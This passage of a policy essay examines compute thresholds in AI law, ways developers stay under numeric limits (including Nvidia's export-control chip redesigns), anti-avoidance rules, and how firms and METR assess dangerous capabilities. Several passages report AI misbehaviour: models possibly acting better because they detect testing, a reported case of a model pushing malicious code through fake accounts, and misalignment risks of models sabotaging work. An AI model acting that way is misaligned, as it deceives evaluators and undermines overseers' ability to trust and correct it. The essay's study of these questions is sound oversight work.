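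The gap is wider for specialised models. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 and found none, so a general threshold at that level misses even the most powerful tools for designing proteins or analysing genomes. To cover such tools, the Biden order set a separate threshold of 10^23, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One model appeared to have passed it by April 2024, according to Heim. A general threshold would also miss a small model built to find flaws in software, and lawmakers have no obvious equivalent of "biological sequence data" with which to define such a model.

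### When the measure itself goes out of date

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article, borrows its central term from AI safety research. It defines governance misspecification as what happens when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The article predicts that a compute threshold will soon become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, because cheaper computing lets more developers cross the line while better algorithms let them build equally capable models below it.

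It cites American export controls on supercomputers as a warning. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996. They raised it again in 1999 and three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original. By then the revisions were not much use, because buyers could link ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

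The early revisions updated a number that had gone out of date, and the same repair can work for AI. If training methods became three times as efficient, a legislature could divide its threshold by three. Clusters were a worse problem because the speed of a single machine was no longer a good measure of what a buyer could do. Epoch AI and its co-writers from Google DeepMind make the same distinction for AI. They think periodic updates could handle ordinary progress in the main training run, but that distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training are changing which compute matters, and that nobody yet understands these changes well enough to write them into a formula.

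AI compute is not yet where supercomputer speed was in the late 1990s. The leading companies still spend enormous sums on training, and nobody has shown that a developer can reach the frontier by combining many small models. Open-weight models are closer to that point. Epoch AI expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available within a year in models that run on a personal computer. A model of that size, with perhaps 30 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, would take about 5.4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below both thresholds.

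### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude proxy, but argue that it only has to identify which models need a closer look. Heim argues that crossing a threshold should trigger further evaluation, not determine a model's final legal treatment. Pistillo and colleagues call the threshold a "filter" and want a way to update it. Transformer describes a two-stage system in which developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators impose restrictions only on the basis of the results. It argues that without the threshold, developers would have to run thousands of expensive tests on models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

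This approach is a good answer to over-inclusion, provided that the first stage is light. Testing a harmless ageing model wastes some money, but banning it or requiring heavy security would waste much more. The approach also answers Cohere's point that compute doesn't reflect safety training. A regulator would want to examine a powerful model before relying on its safeguards, so it makes sense to leave them out of the trigger.

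The filter defence is much weaker against under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the later tests. Transformer acknowledges the problem and suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering, or covering any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. The last suggestion would catch a strong distilled model, but someone would have to judge which abilities are similar, so the trigger would no longer be a bright line.

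The argument also depended on new dangers appearing first in the models with the most training compute. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but the evidence since has been mixed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Choosing the largest training run would therefore have been a poor way to find the most capable model. Training compute works better for identifying companies. From August 2025 to June 2026, eight models in turn set the record on Epoch AI's capability index, and all came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, each of which already had several models above 10^25. A law that used the number to identify developers, and then covered everything they released, would have included all eight. It would have missed DeepSeek,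 which has no model on Epoch's list of 33 models above 10^25.

How long a fixed compute threshold stays useful depends largely on how fast training becomes more efficient. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in two and a half years. Epoch AI's estimates range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so the same tenfold drop could take anywhere from about sixteen months to four years. The number of models above 10^26 is also projected to grow eightfold between 2026 and 2028. A fair guess, therefore, is that a threshold will work roughly as intended for two or three years, or less if the main concern is open-weight models.

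A threshold could instead move with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 new models would qualify in 2030, compared with a cumulative total of 235 above 10^26. The regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which leading companies increasingly don't disclose. A model could also drop out of coverage without becoming any less dangerous, because a competitor had trained a bigger one.

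## Can developers stay under the line, and can the law stop them?

A developer can end up below a compute threshold without trying to, because its training methods have improved. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that companies would look for such savings even without regulation, because computing power costs money. A European Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the remedy is to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with measures of capability.

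Avoidance is different because the developer changes its plans in response to the law. If duties begin at 10^26 operations, a company that stops a run at 9.9 × 10^25 to avoid them is acting legally unless the law provides otherwise. But it breaks the law if it uses 2 × 10^26 operations and reports 9 × 10^25. False reporting has to be addressed through inspection and penalties, since better definitions won't prevent it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre distinguishes between checking a figure that a developer has declared and finding a training run that it never mentioned.

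People often call all of these problems "gaming the threshold", which hides that each needs its own remedy. Careful drafting mostly helps against lawful planning to stay under the threshold.

### Ways to stay under, and the clauses that answer them

The simplest way to stay under the line is to train in stages. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer that already has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Suppose the existing model took 8 × 10^25 operations. Training a replacement from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 would cross the American line. The developer could instead train the existing model for another 4 × 10^25 operations, which reaches the same total but stays under the line if the law counts only the original run.

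Legislators can answer this by counting later training too, as California's SB 53 does. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that US regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because smaller amounts do little for general performance. Counting everything seems better, because a 15% cutoff gives developers a second line to stay under. A developer could add 14% to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and reach 1.03 × 10^26, but the added training would not count toward the threshold.

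A developer can also save compute by distilling a small model from a larger one, or by adding parameters to a trained model instead of starting again. Another option is to run a smaller model for longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators adjust for these savings, which they estimate roughly as follows.

| Technique | Saving in training compute | Training that might match a 10^26 run |
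|---|---|---|
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10 times | As little as 10^25 |
| Expanding a trained model | 20% to 76% | 2.4 to 8 × 10^25 |
| 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | About 100 times | About 10^24 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute per answer, for maths and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^22 to 10^23 |

These figures come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes, and the ranges are wide. A regulator that adjusted for expansion would have to decide whether to treat a 5 × 10^25 run as about 6 × 10^25 or as 2 × 10^26, and only the higher figure crosses the American line. Compute per answer is even harder to include because it depends on how people use the model after release, and a developer needs to know before release whether the law applies.

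An equivalent-performance clause avoids these conversions. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a clause covers a highly capable model whether its developer was avoiding the law or had become more efficient. But the developer has to predict how well its model will perform and what a court will think it should have expected.

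Legislators dropped the clause when they amended the bill, after critics said the bill would stifle innovation, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The final version, which Governor Newsom vetoed, required a model both to pass 10^26 operations and to cost more than $100 million to train. The old clause would have widened the law's coverage as methods improved, but the cost floor would have narrowed it as computing became cheaper and given developers a second number to stay under.

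A company could also divide the work between subsidiaries. If one trains the model and another sells it, neither may look like a large AI developer. The usual answer is to treat related companies as one. The House bill adds up the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) goes further and defines a "developer" to include separate legal entities that formally collaborate on a model, even if neither controls the other.

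Such clauses are hard to draft. The House bill defines two entities as affiliates if one controls the other "through an intermediary", or if a third controls both in that way. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common case. A court would probably reject that reading, but a company's lawyers could argue for it.

Finally, a company might hold its revenue or spending below a cut-off, perhaps by delaying a large contract until January. A longer look-back period makes this less useful. The House bill defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The test applies again on the first day of every month, so one quarter of low revenue or spending would make little difference. But a developer has to meet both conditions, so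 a laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money and had almost no revenue would not qualify.

### Has any AI developer done this?

There is no public case of an AI developer shrinking a model or rearranging its companies to escape a legal threshold, though many people expect it. Cohere warned that thresholds could encourage developers to game them, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports worries that companies will stay just under SB 53's limits on compute and revenue. These are predictions about new laws. The EU's duties began in August 2025, and SB 53 is little more than a year old.

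Avoidance would also be hard to detect. Tax economists look for "bunching", an unusual number of people reporting incomes just below a cut-off. That method needs many cases, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites an April 2025 estimate that only two public models exceeded 10^26 operations. Outsiders' estimates of undisclosed compute are also too rough to distinguish a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations from one of 1.5 × 10^26.

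Even with a precise figure, it would be hard to tell whether a developer had stayed under the line on purpose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run came in just under the European line, but nothing else suggests avoidance, and the developer would have gained little from it because later training counts too. A company can nearly always explain a smaller run by its budget, chip supply or a better training method. Convincing evidence would probably have to come from internal documents or an employee.

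The laws' requirements are also light enough that avoiding them may not be worth the trouble. According to Brookings, much of SB 53 codifies what the main companies already claimed to be doing, and penalties are limited to $1 million per violation. A company competing at the frontier would lose more by weakening its flagship model than by publishing a safety framework. If crossing a threshold led to a ban, a licence requirement or a long delay, the absence of avoidance cases so far would be much less reassuring.

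### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The only documented case of a company designing a product around a numeric AI rule involves chips, where the law put a large business at risk. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of the chips that companies use to train large AI models. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, had expected about $400 million in quarterly sales in China.

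According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the restriction covered chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. That score is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia needed to change only one of these figures, and it chose the data rate. In November 2022 it began selling the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told Tech Monitor that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. It then released the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the data rate cut by about half, though it would not give Data Center Dynamics the exact differences. SemiAnalysis judged that the modified chips performed nearly identically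 to the originals in actual AI work, and estimated that hundreds of thousands were shipped to China.

This planning was lawful and open. On 17 October 2023, a year and ten days after the original restrictions, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded by announcing in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was dropping the data-rate condition. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered any chip with a processing score of at least 4,800. It also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. The density test stopped buyers from reaching the same total with a larger number of small, equally advanced chips.

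Nvidia told investors that the new rule covered both the A800 and the H800 (Simpson Thacher, 2023), then designed three more chips for China. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). The government's previous correction had taken a year. Raimondo also wanted to move toward what legal theory calls a standard. She proposed telling companies which abilities the government meant to deny China, so that they would not simply work to a specification (Tom's Hardware, *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*).

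The Nvidia case shows that a company will design its products to stay under a numerical limit when enough money depends on it. It also shows that when a rule applies only if two conditions are both met, a company can escape it by avoiding whichever condition is easier to avoid. SB 53's strictest duties and the House bill's developer categories also use joint conditions. But Nvidia's conduct was unusually easy to see because customers and journalists could compare the chips' specifications. An AI developer that trimmed a training run would not have to publish anything comparable.

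### A standard behind the rule

Tax authorities have had this problem for much longer. They close one scheme with a specific rule, and advisers find another outside its wording. Many countries have therefore added a general anti-avoidance standard, which lets officials or courts disregard an arrangement that complies with the wording of the law but has little purpose other than reducing tax. American courts developed several versions, including the economic-substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Courts applying it consider whether a transaction meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from the tax saved, and whether the taxpayer had a substantial reason for it other than tax.

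Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, explains how such doctrines can reduce waste. Suppose a company pays advisers $30 million for a scheme that saves it $100 million in tax. The $100 million stays with the company instead of going to the Treasury, but the advisers' $30 million worth of work produces nothing useful. If a court would disregard the scheme, the company has no reason to buy it. Weisbach expresses this through the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly reported income responds to tax. A stronger doctrine lowers that response, so the tax system causes less waste. But officials cannot identify avoidance perfectly, and taxpayers distort their behaviour in response to the doctrine itself.

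A comparable clause in an AI law might treat a developer as above the threshold if a main purpose of its arrangements was to stay below it. This would work reasonably well against artificial corporate structures. If a company moved half of a training run to a new subsidiary with no staff of its own, it might have no engineering or business reason to give a court.

The same clause would be weak against a smaller training run, because using less compute saves money and so the developer always has an ordinary reason to do it. An equivalent-performance clause handles that case better because it applies to the resulting model regardless of motive. Nvidia's chips are an intermediate case. Cutting the data rate had no evident benefit to customers, which suggests avoidance, but selling a product that the law allows is also a normal business purpose.

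An anti-avoidance standard sacrifices some of the certainty that makes a numerical threshold attractive. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?* discusses a definition by the English judge Lord Denning, under which an arrangement is avoidance if one can tell that somebody carried it out in that particular way to avoid tax. This definition is nearly circular. In practice, people recognise avoidance by signs such as artificiality and the lack of any real business risk, and reasonable judges can weigh those signs differently.

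Scholars also disagree about whether the uncertainty makes companies behave better. Kennedy argued that a cautious company keeps well away from a line it cannot see. Raskolnikov, in *Probabilistic Compliance*, finds that lower uncertainty tends to produce more compliant positions. For example, if a developer's lawyers put the chance of losing in court at 50% for an aggressive arrangement and 45% for a modest one, the developer gains little by choosing the modest one. If clearer guidance moved those chances to 90% and 10%, the developer would have a strong reason to choose the modest one.

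Still, an anti-avoidance clause used as a backstop creates much less uncertainty than a trigger based only on a standard. A start-up at 10^23 operations could ignore the clause, as could a company openly above 10^26. It would mainly create doubt for developers close to the line whose arrangements are hard to explain. The clause could also spare legislators from trying to foresee every scheme, which can make rules hard to understand. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of specialists could fully understand its 2022 chip rule. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations anyway.

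Advance decisions can reduce the remaining doubt. Under the 2023 chip rule, a company must notify the Bureau before exporting certain chips just below the main limit to China, and the Bureau decides within 25 days whether the company needs a licence. An AI regulator could offer a similar service to developers planning a run near the threshold, ideally before they spend the money. The regulator could probably rule on a corporate structure from documents alone, but a ruling on equivalent performance would have to be provisional until someone tested the finished model.

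## How do capability assessments work, and do assessors agree?

A regulator can check a developer's compute figure against its hardware or cloud bills, but finding out what a model can do requires somebody to test it and interpret the results. Leading AI companies already do this under their own safety policies. They describe a dangerous ability in advance, test new models for it, and add safeguards if they decide a model has reached the described level. A European official deciding whether to designate a model for its capabilities would face much the same task.

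### One assessment from start to finish

Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons risk, for example, begins with a description of the danger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the first of two chemical and biological thresholds if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The 2025 version used similar wording. Nobody has put a number on "significantly". The drafters also had to decide whose abilities mattered, since a model that is little use to a beginner might still help a professional virologist.

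Assessors then run the tests. Some are quick and cheap, such as questions about biology. Others are slow, such as wet-lab trials, in which people do real laboratory work. Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that seem to need the same skills. Test results can also understate what a model can do, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

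Experts then have to decide what the results mean, which Anthropic has found difficult. Explaining a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive wet-lab trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

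Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards in May 2025. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies in effect acted on a lower threshold than the one they had written down, and how much lower depended on how sure they wanted to be. If assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model has reached the threshold, a company that adds safeguards only when the threshold has probably been reached will add none, while a company that wants to be 95% sure the model is below the threshold will add them. Written thresholds rarely specify the required level of confidence.

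The last step is to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and this judgment can also be wrong. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), controls on who can use a model without the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in summer 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

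### How three companies word the same threshold

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind released the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Both policies have a threshold for help with biological weapons that is roughly comparable to Anthropic's.

| | Who gets the help | How much help | What harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
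| **OpenAI** (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 gave | Known biological or chemical threats |
| **Google DeepMind** (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in a set of reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

The same model could reach one of these thresholds and not another. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. An assessor who compared it with today's tools might find that it added very little, because a rival's model already gave the same help. Under that approach, a whole industry could become dangerous without any one company crossing its threshold. Anthropic's first threshold has no stated baseline, though its second, for novel weapons, gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of one.

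Google DeepMind's wording requires a different kind of estimate. Earlier versions referred to a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event, but the current one refers to "expected harm," which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Assessors therefore also have to consider how many people would try to make a weapon and how often they would succeed, and biology tests do not provide those figures.

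Anthropic's second threshold is more detailed and applies when a model could replace the human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The policy describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and weapons whose effects could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It estimates that the world has roughly a few hundred relevant experts. These details make the danger easier to picture, but an assessor still has to judge whether a model could replace such an expert.

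### Why not use a test score?

A company or legislature could avoid much of this by choosing a test and a cutoff score. For instance, it could require safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 80 of 100 expert biology questions. That would be a rule in Kaplow's sense, with most of the problems of a compute threshold.

Chance alone would put some models on the wrong side of an 80% threshold. A model that would get 78% of all such questions right has a little over a one-in-three chance of scoring 80 or more on a random set of 100, and a model that would get 82% right has about a one-in-four chance of falling short. A test with 1,000 questions would cut the first model's chance of passing to about 7%, but experts would have to write all the questions, and the more precise score would still measure only how well the model answers biology questions.

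Tests also go out of date faster than compute thresholds do. The evaluation nonprofit METR ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It had to use judgment to conclude that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend across earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

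Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, specified evaluations in advance. It called for testers to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company replaced these rules with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It thought having its board approve tests in advance was impractical because the most accurate ones changed so often, and it worried that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody yet knew how to predict such margins with confidence.

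A number can also be so hard to measure that assessors still have to rely heavily on judgment. For example, one way for a model to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. The policy explains that if a normal year brings three times more compute and three times better algorithms, progress is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. But assessors must also estimate what progress would have been without much help from AI, and how much of the increase came from automation rather than new staff or more chips.

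Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026. The July revision excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down, since the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### From firm triggers to overall judgment

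The consequences of reaching a threshold have loosened as well. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or already had the stronger safeguards. Some thresholds had already softened. In the 2024 version, the threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently became a "checkpoint", so reaching it led to more testing instead of automatic safeguards. In May 2025, the same month that the stronger safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

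The February 2026 rewrite went much further. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations call for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. It does promise to delay its work in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

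Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. It had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it thought the world could become less safe if one careful company stopped while others continued. It also considered fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid. A few weeks earlier, it had written that determining that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

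The first reason supports the 2024 change well, because a company that cannot design a reliable test should not base its decision on one test. It supports the 2026 change much more weakly. A company that is unsure whether its model has reached a threshold can still promise to wait until it has safeguards, as Anthropic's precautionary decision in 2025 showed. The promise became harder to keep because of competition and because one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels.

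Critics have focused on the promise Anthropic dropped. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints about the company from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The research organisation GovAI took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies reacted.

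OpenAI moved in a similar direction. Its first framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed the release of highly capable models if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. An internal group assesses whether they do, and then the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The trend is less clear at Google DeepMind, which has long used test scores as an early warning that prompts a fuller assessment.

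### What METR made of Anthropic's judgment

Anthropic now publishes its overall judgments in risk reports, which outsiders can review. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other dangers, misalignment in high-stakes settings, or the risk that models pursuing goals their developers did not intend will sabotage important work. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

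The argument is made up of claims expressed in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four narrower claims, two "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process and tests of the models' behaviour. How far four such claims support a stronger one depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds that such a misalignment exists, and each line of evidence, taken alone, cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1%. If they share the same flaw, so that the last three add nothing, the probability is still 25%.

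Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this section for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

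This agreement is fragile. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to do serious damage, the next model could raise it even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place. A regulator who read only the shared conclusion that the risk is low would not know that.

METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. Part of the report's evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

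The two disagreed more about a specific threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The evaluators had seen much more of the company's internal information by then, but a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

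These reviews are useful but poor evidence that assessors would agree if they worked separately. METR read Anthropic's conclusion before forming its own. Assessors can also agree often by chance when most models are on the same side of the line. If two assessors each flagged one model in ten as dangerous at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, mostly on models neither had flagged. A proper study would have several teams assess the same models without seeing each other's answers, and include many borderline cases. Diver proposed an experiment of this kind for legal norms in 1983, and there seems to be no published equivalent for dangerous capabilities in AI.

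### Nursing-home inspectors and sentencing judges

Other fields have measured how consistently assessors apply standards, with mixed results. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home inspection in Australia, which had 31 broad standards, such as whether a home provided a homelike environment, with inspection in the US, which had more than 500 specific federal rules. They found that inspectors applied the Australian standards more reliably, although lawyers would normally expect the American system to be more consistent. When independent raters checked Australian homes, their total compliance scores correlated with the official ones at above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

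The number of American rules was a large part of the problem. No inspector could check 500 rules properly, so each concentrated on the ones they knew or cared about, which varied between inspectors. The Australian teams could consider all 31 standards and discuss the evidence with each other, the staff and the residents.

This comparison can prove only so much, because the two countries differed in many ways besides the number of rules, including how inspectors worked and how often disputes went to court. Inspectors' total scores can also correlate highly even when they disagree about individual standards. For example, two inspectors might both give a home 25 out of 31 but fail it on different standards. Such disagreement matters for AI because a safety decision can depend on a single threshold.

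Criminal sentencing gives the opposite result. Until the late 1980s, US federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. Congress then had a commission write guidelines, which set a range of months for each combination of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared the sentences of judges in courts that assign cases at random. Over many cases, each judge in a courthouse should get a similar mix of defendants, so a lasting difference in average sentences probably comes from the judges themselves. The expected difference between two typical judges fell from about 17% of the average sentence (4.9 months) in 1986 and 1987 to about 11% (3.9 months) between 1988 and 1993.

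The Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, which let researchers study the effect of loosening them. Yang (2015), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, studied almost 400,000 defendants and found that sentencing differences between judges had doubled.

Rules reduced disagreement among judges, but by less than their supporters might have hoped. Among inspectors, a few broad standards worked better than a large number of rules. The way people work probably explains much of this. The Australian inspectors worked in teams, saw many similar homes and discussed their findings, whereas a sentencing judge usually decides alone. Assessors of frontier AI can work in teams, but they see only a few new models a year and have to keep replacing their tests. They therefore have few similar cases from which to learn to apply a broad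 standard consistently, and will probably disagree quite often about models near a threshold.

Consistency is also different from accuracy. Every assessor could apply a pass mark of 80% identically and clear the same dangerous model.

### Is judgment harder to game?

The usual argument, which is partly right, is that a developer can design a model to stay below a number but cannot design around an expert who considers everything. Nvidia cut its chips' data rate because the rule named that figure, but an expert asked whether the resulting A800 was useful for training large AI models would probably have said yes. Similarly, an assessor can notice that a model fails one biology test but does well on every related task.

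But the expert's conclusion depends on evidence, and the developer supplies much of it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misled METR, but a less scrupulous company could choose which results to emphasise without falsifying any.

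Training can distort the evidence even when nobody intends it to. Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies have made their models safer or have simply trained them to do well on safety tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

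A company that writes its own thresholds can change them. Anthropic publishes its revisions with reasons, and several look like honest attempts to fix unclear wording. But a developer close to a threshold has an interest in how it defines "dramatic acceleration", just as a developer close to 10^26 operations has an interest in how the law counts compute. If a legislature wrote the threshold into law, the developer could no longer change it alone, though it could still dispute what the wording means.

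Judgment is therefore hardest to game when assessors can choose their own tests and see the underlying results. METR took a less favourable view of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples missing from the public report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that now gives some METR staff employee-like access. Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. She considers companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI too imprecise to verify cleanly, and assessors can't catch a company gaming claims that vague.

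## Who might bend a discretionary decision, and what limits them?

Honest assessors can interpret the same ambiguous test differently, but interested parties can also influence an official with discretion to make the wrong decision. An industry can gradually win over the agency that oversees it, and a government can use safety powers against a company it dislikes. Even an official who resists both pressures may depend on the company for most of the facts.

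### Capture by industry

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Each company has a lot at stake in a regulator's decisions and can afford to lobby, while each member of the public has little at stake and rarely follows them. Companies can also use regulation to keep competitors out. A leading AI developer, for instance, might support a licensing test that it can pass and a start-up can't afford.

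Later writers complained that people call a regulator captured whenever they dislike its decisions. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) say that a critic alleging capture has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry, and that the industry deliberately caused the move. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. Evidence that AI companies influence their evaluators therefore doesn't by itself show that evaluation is worthless.

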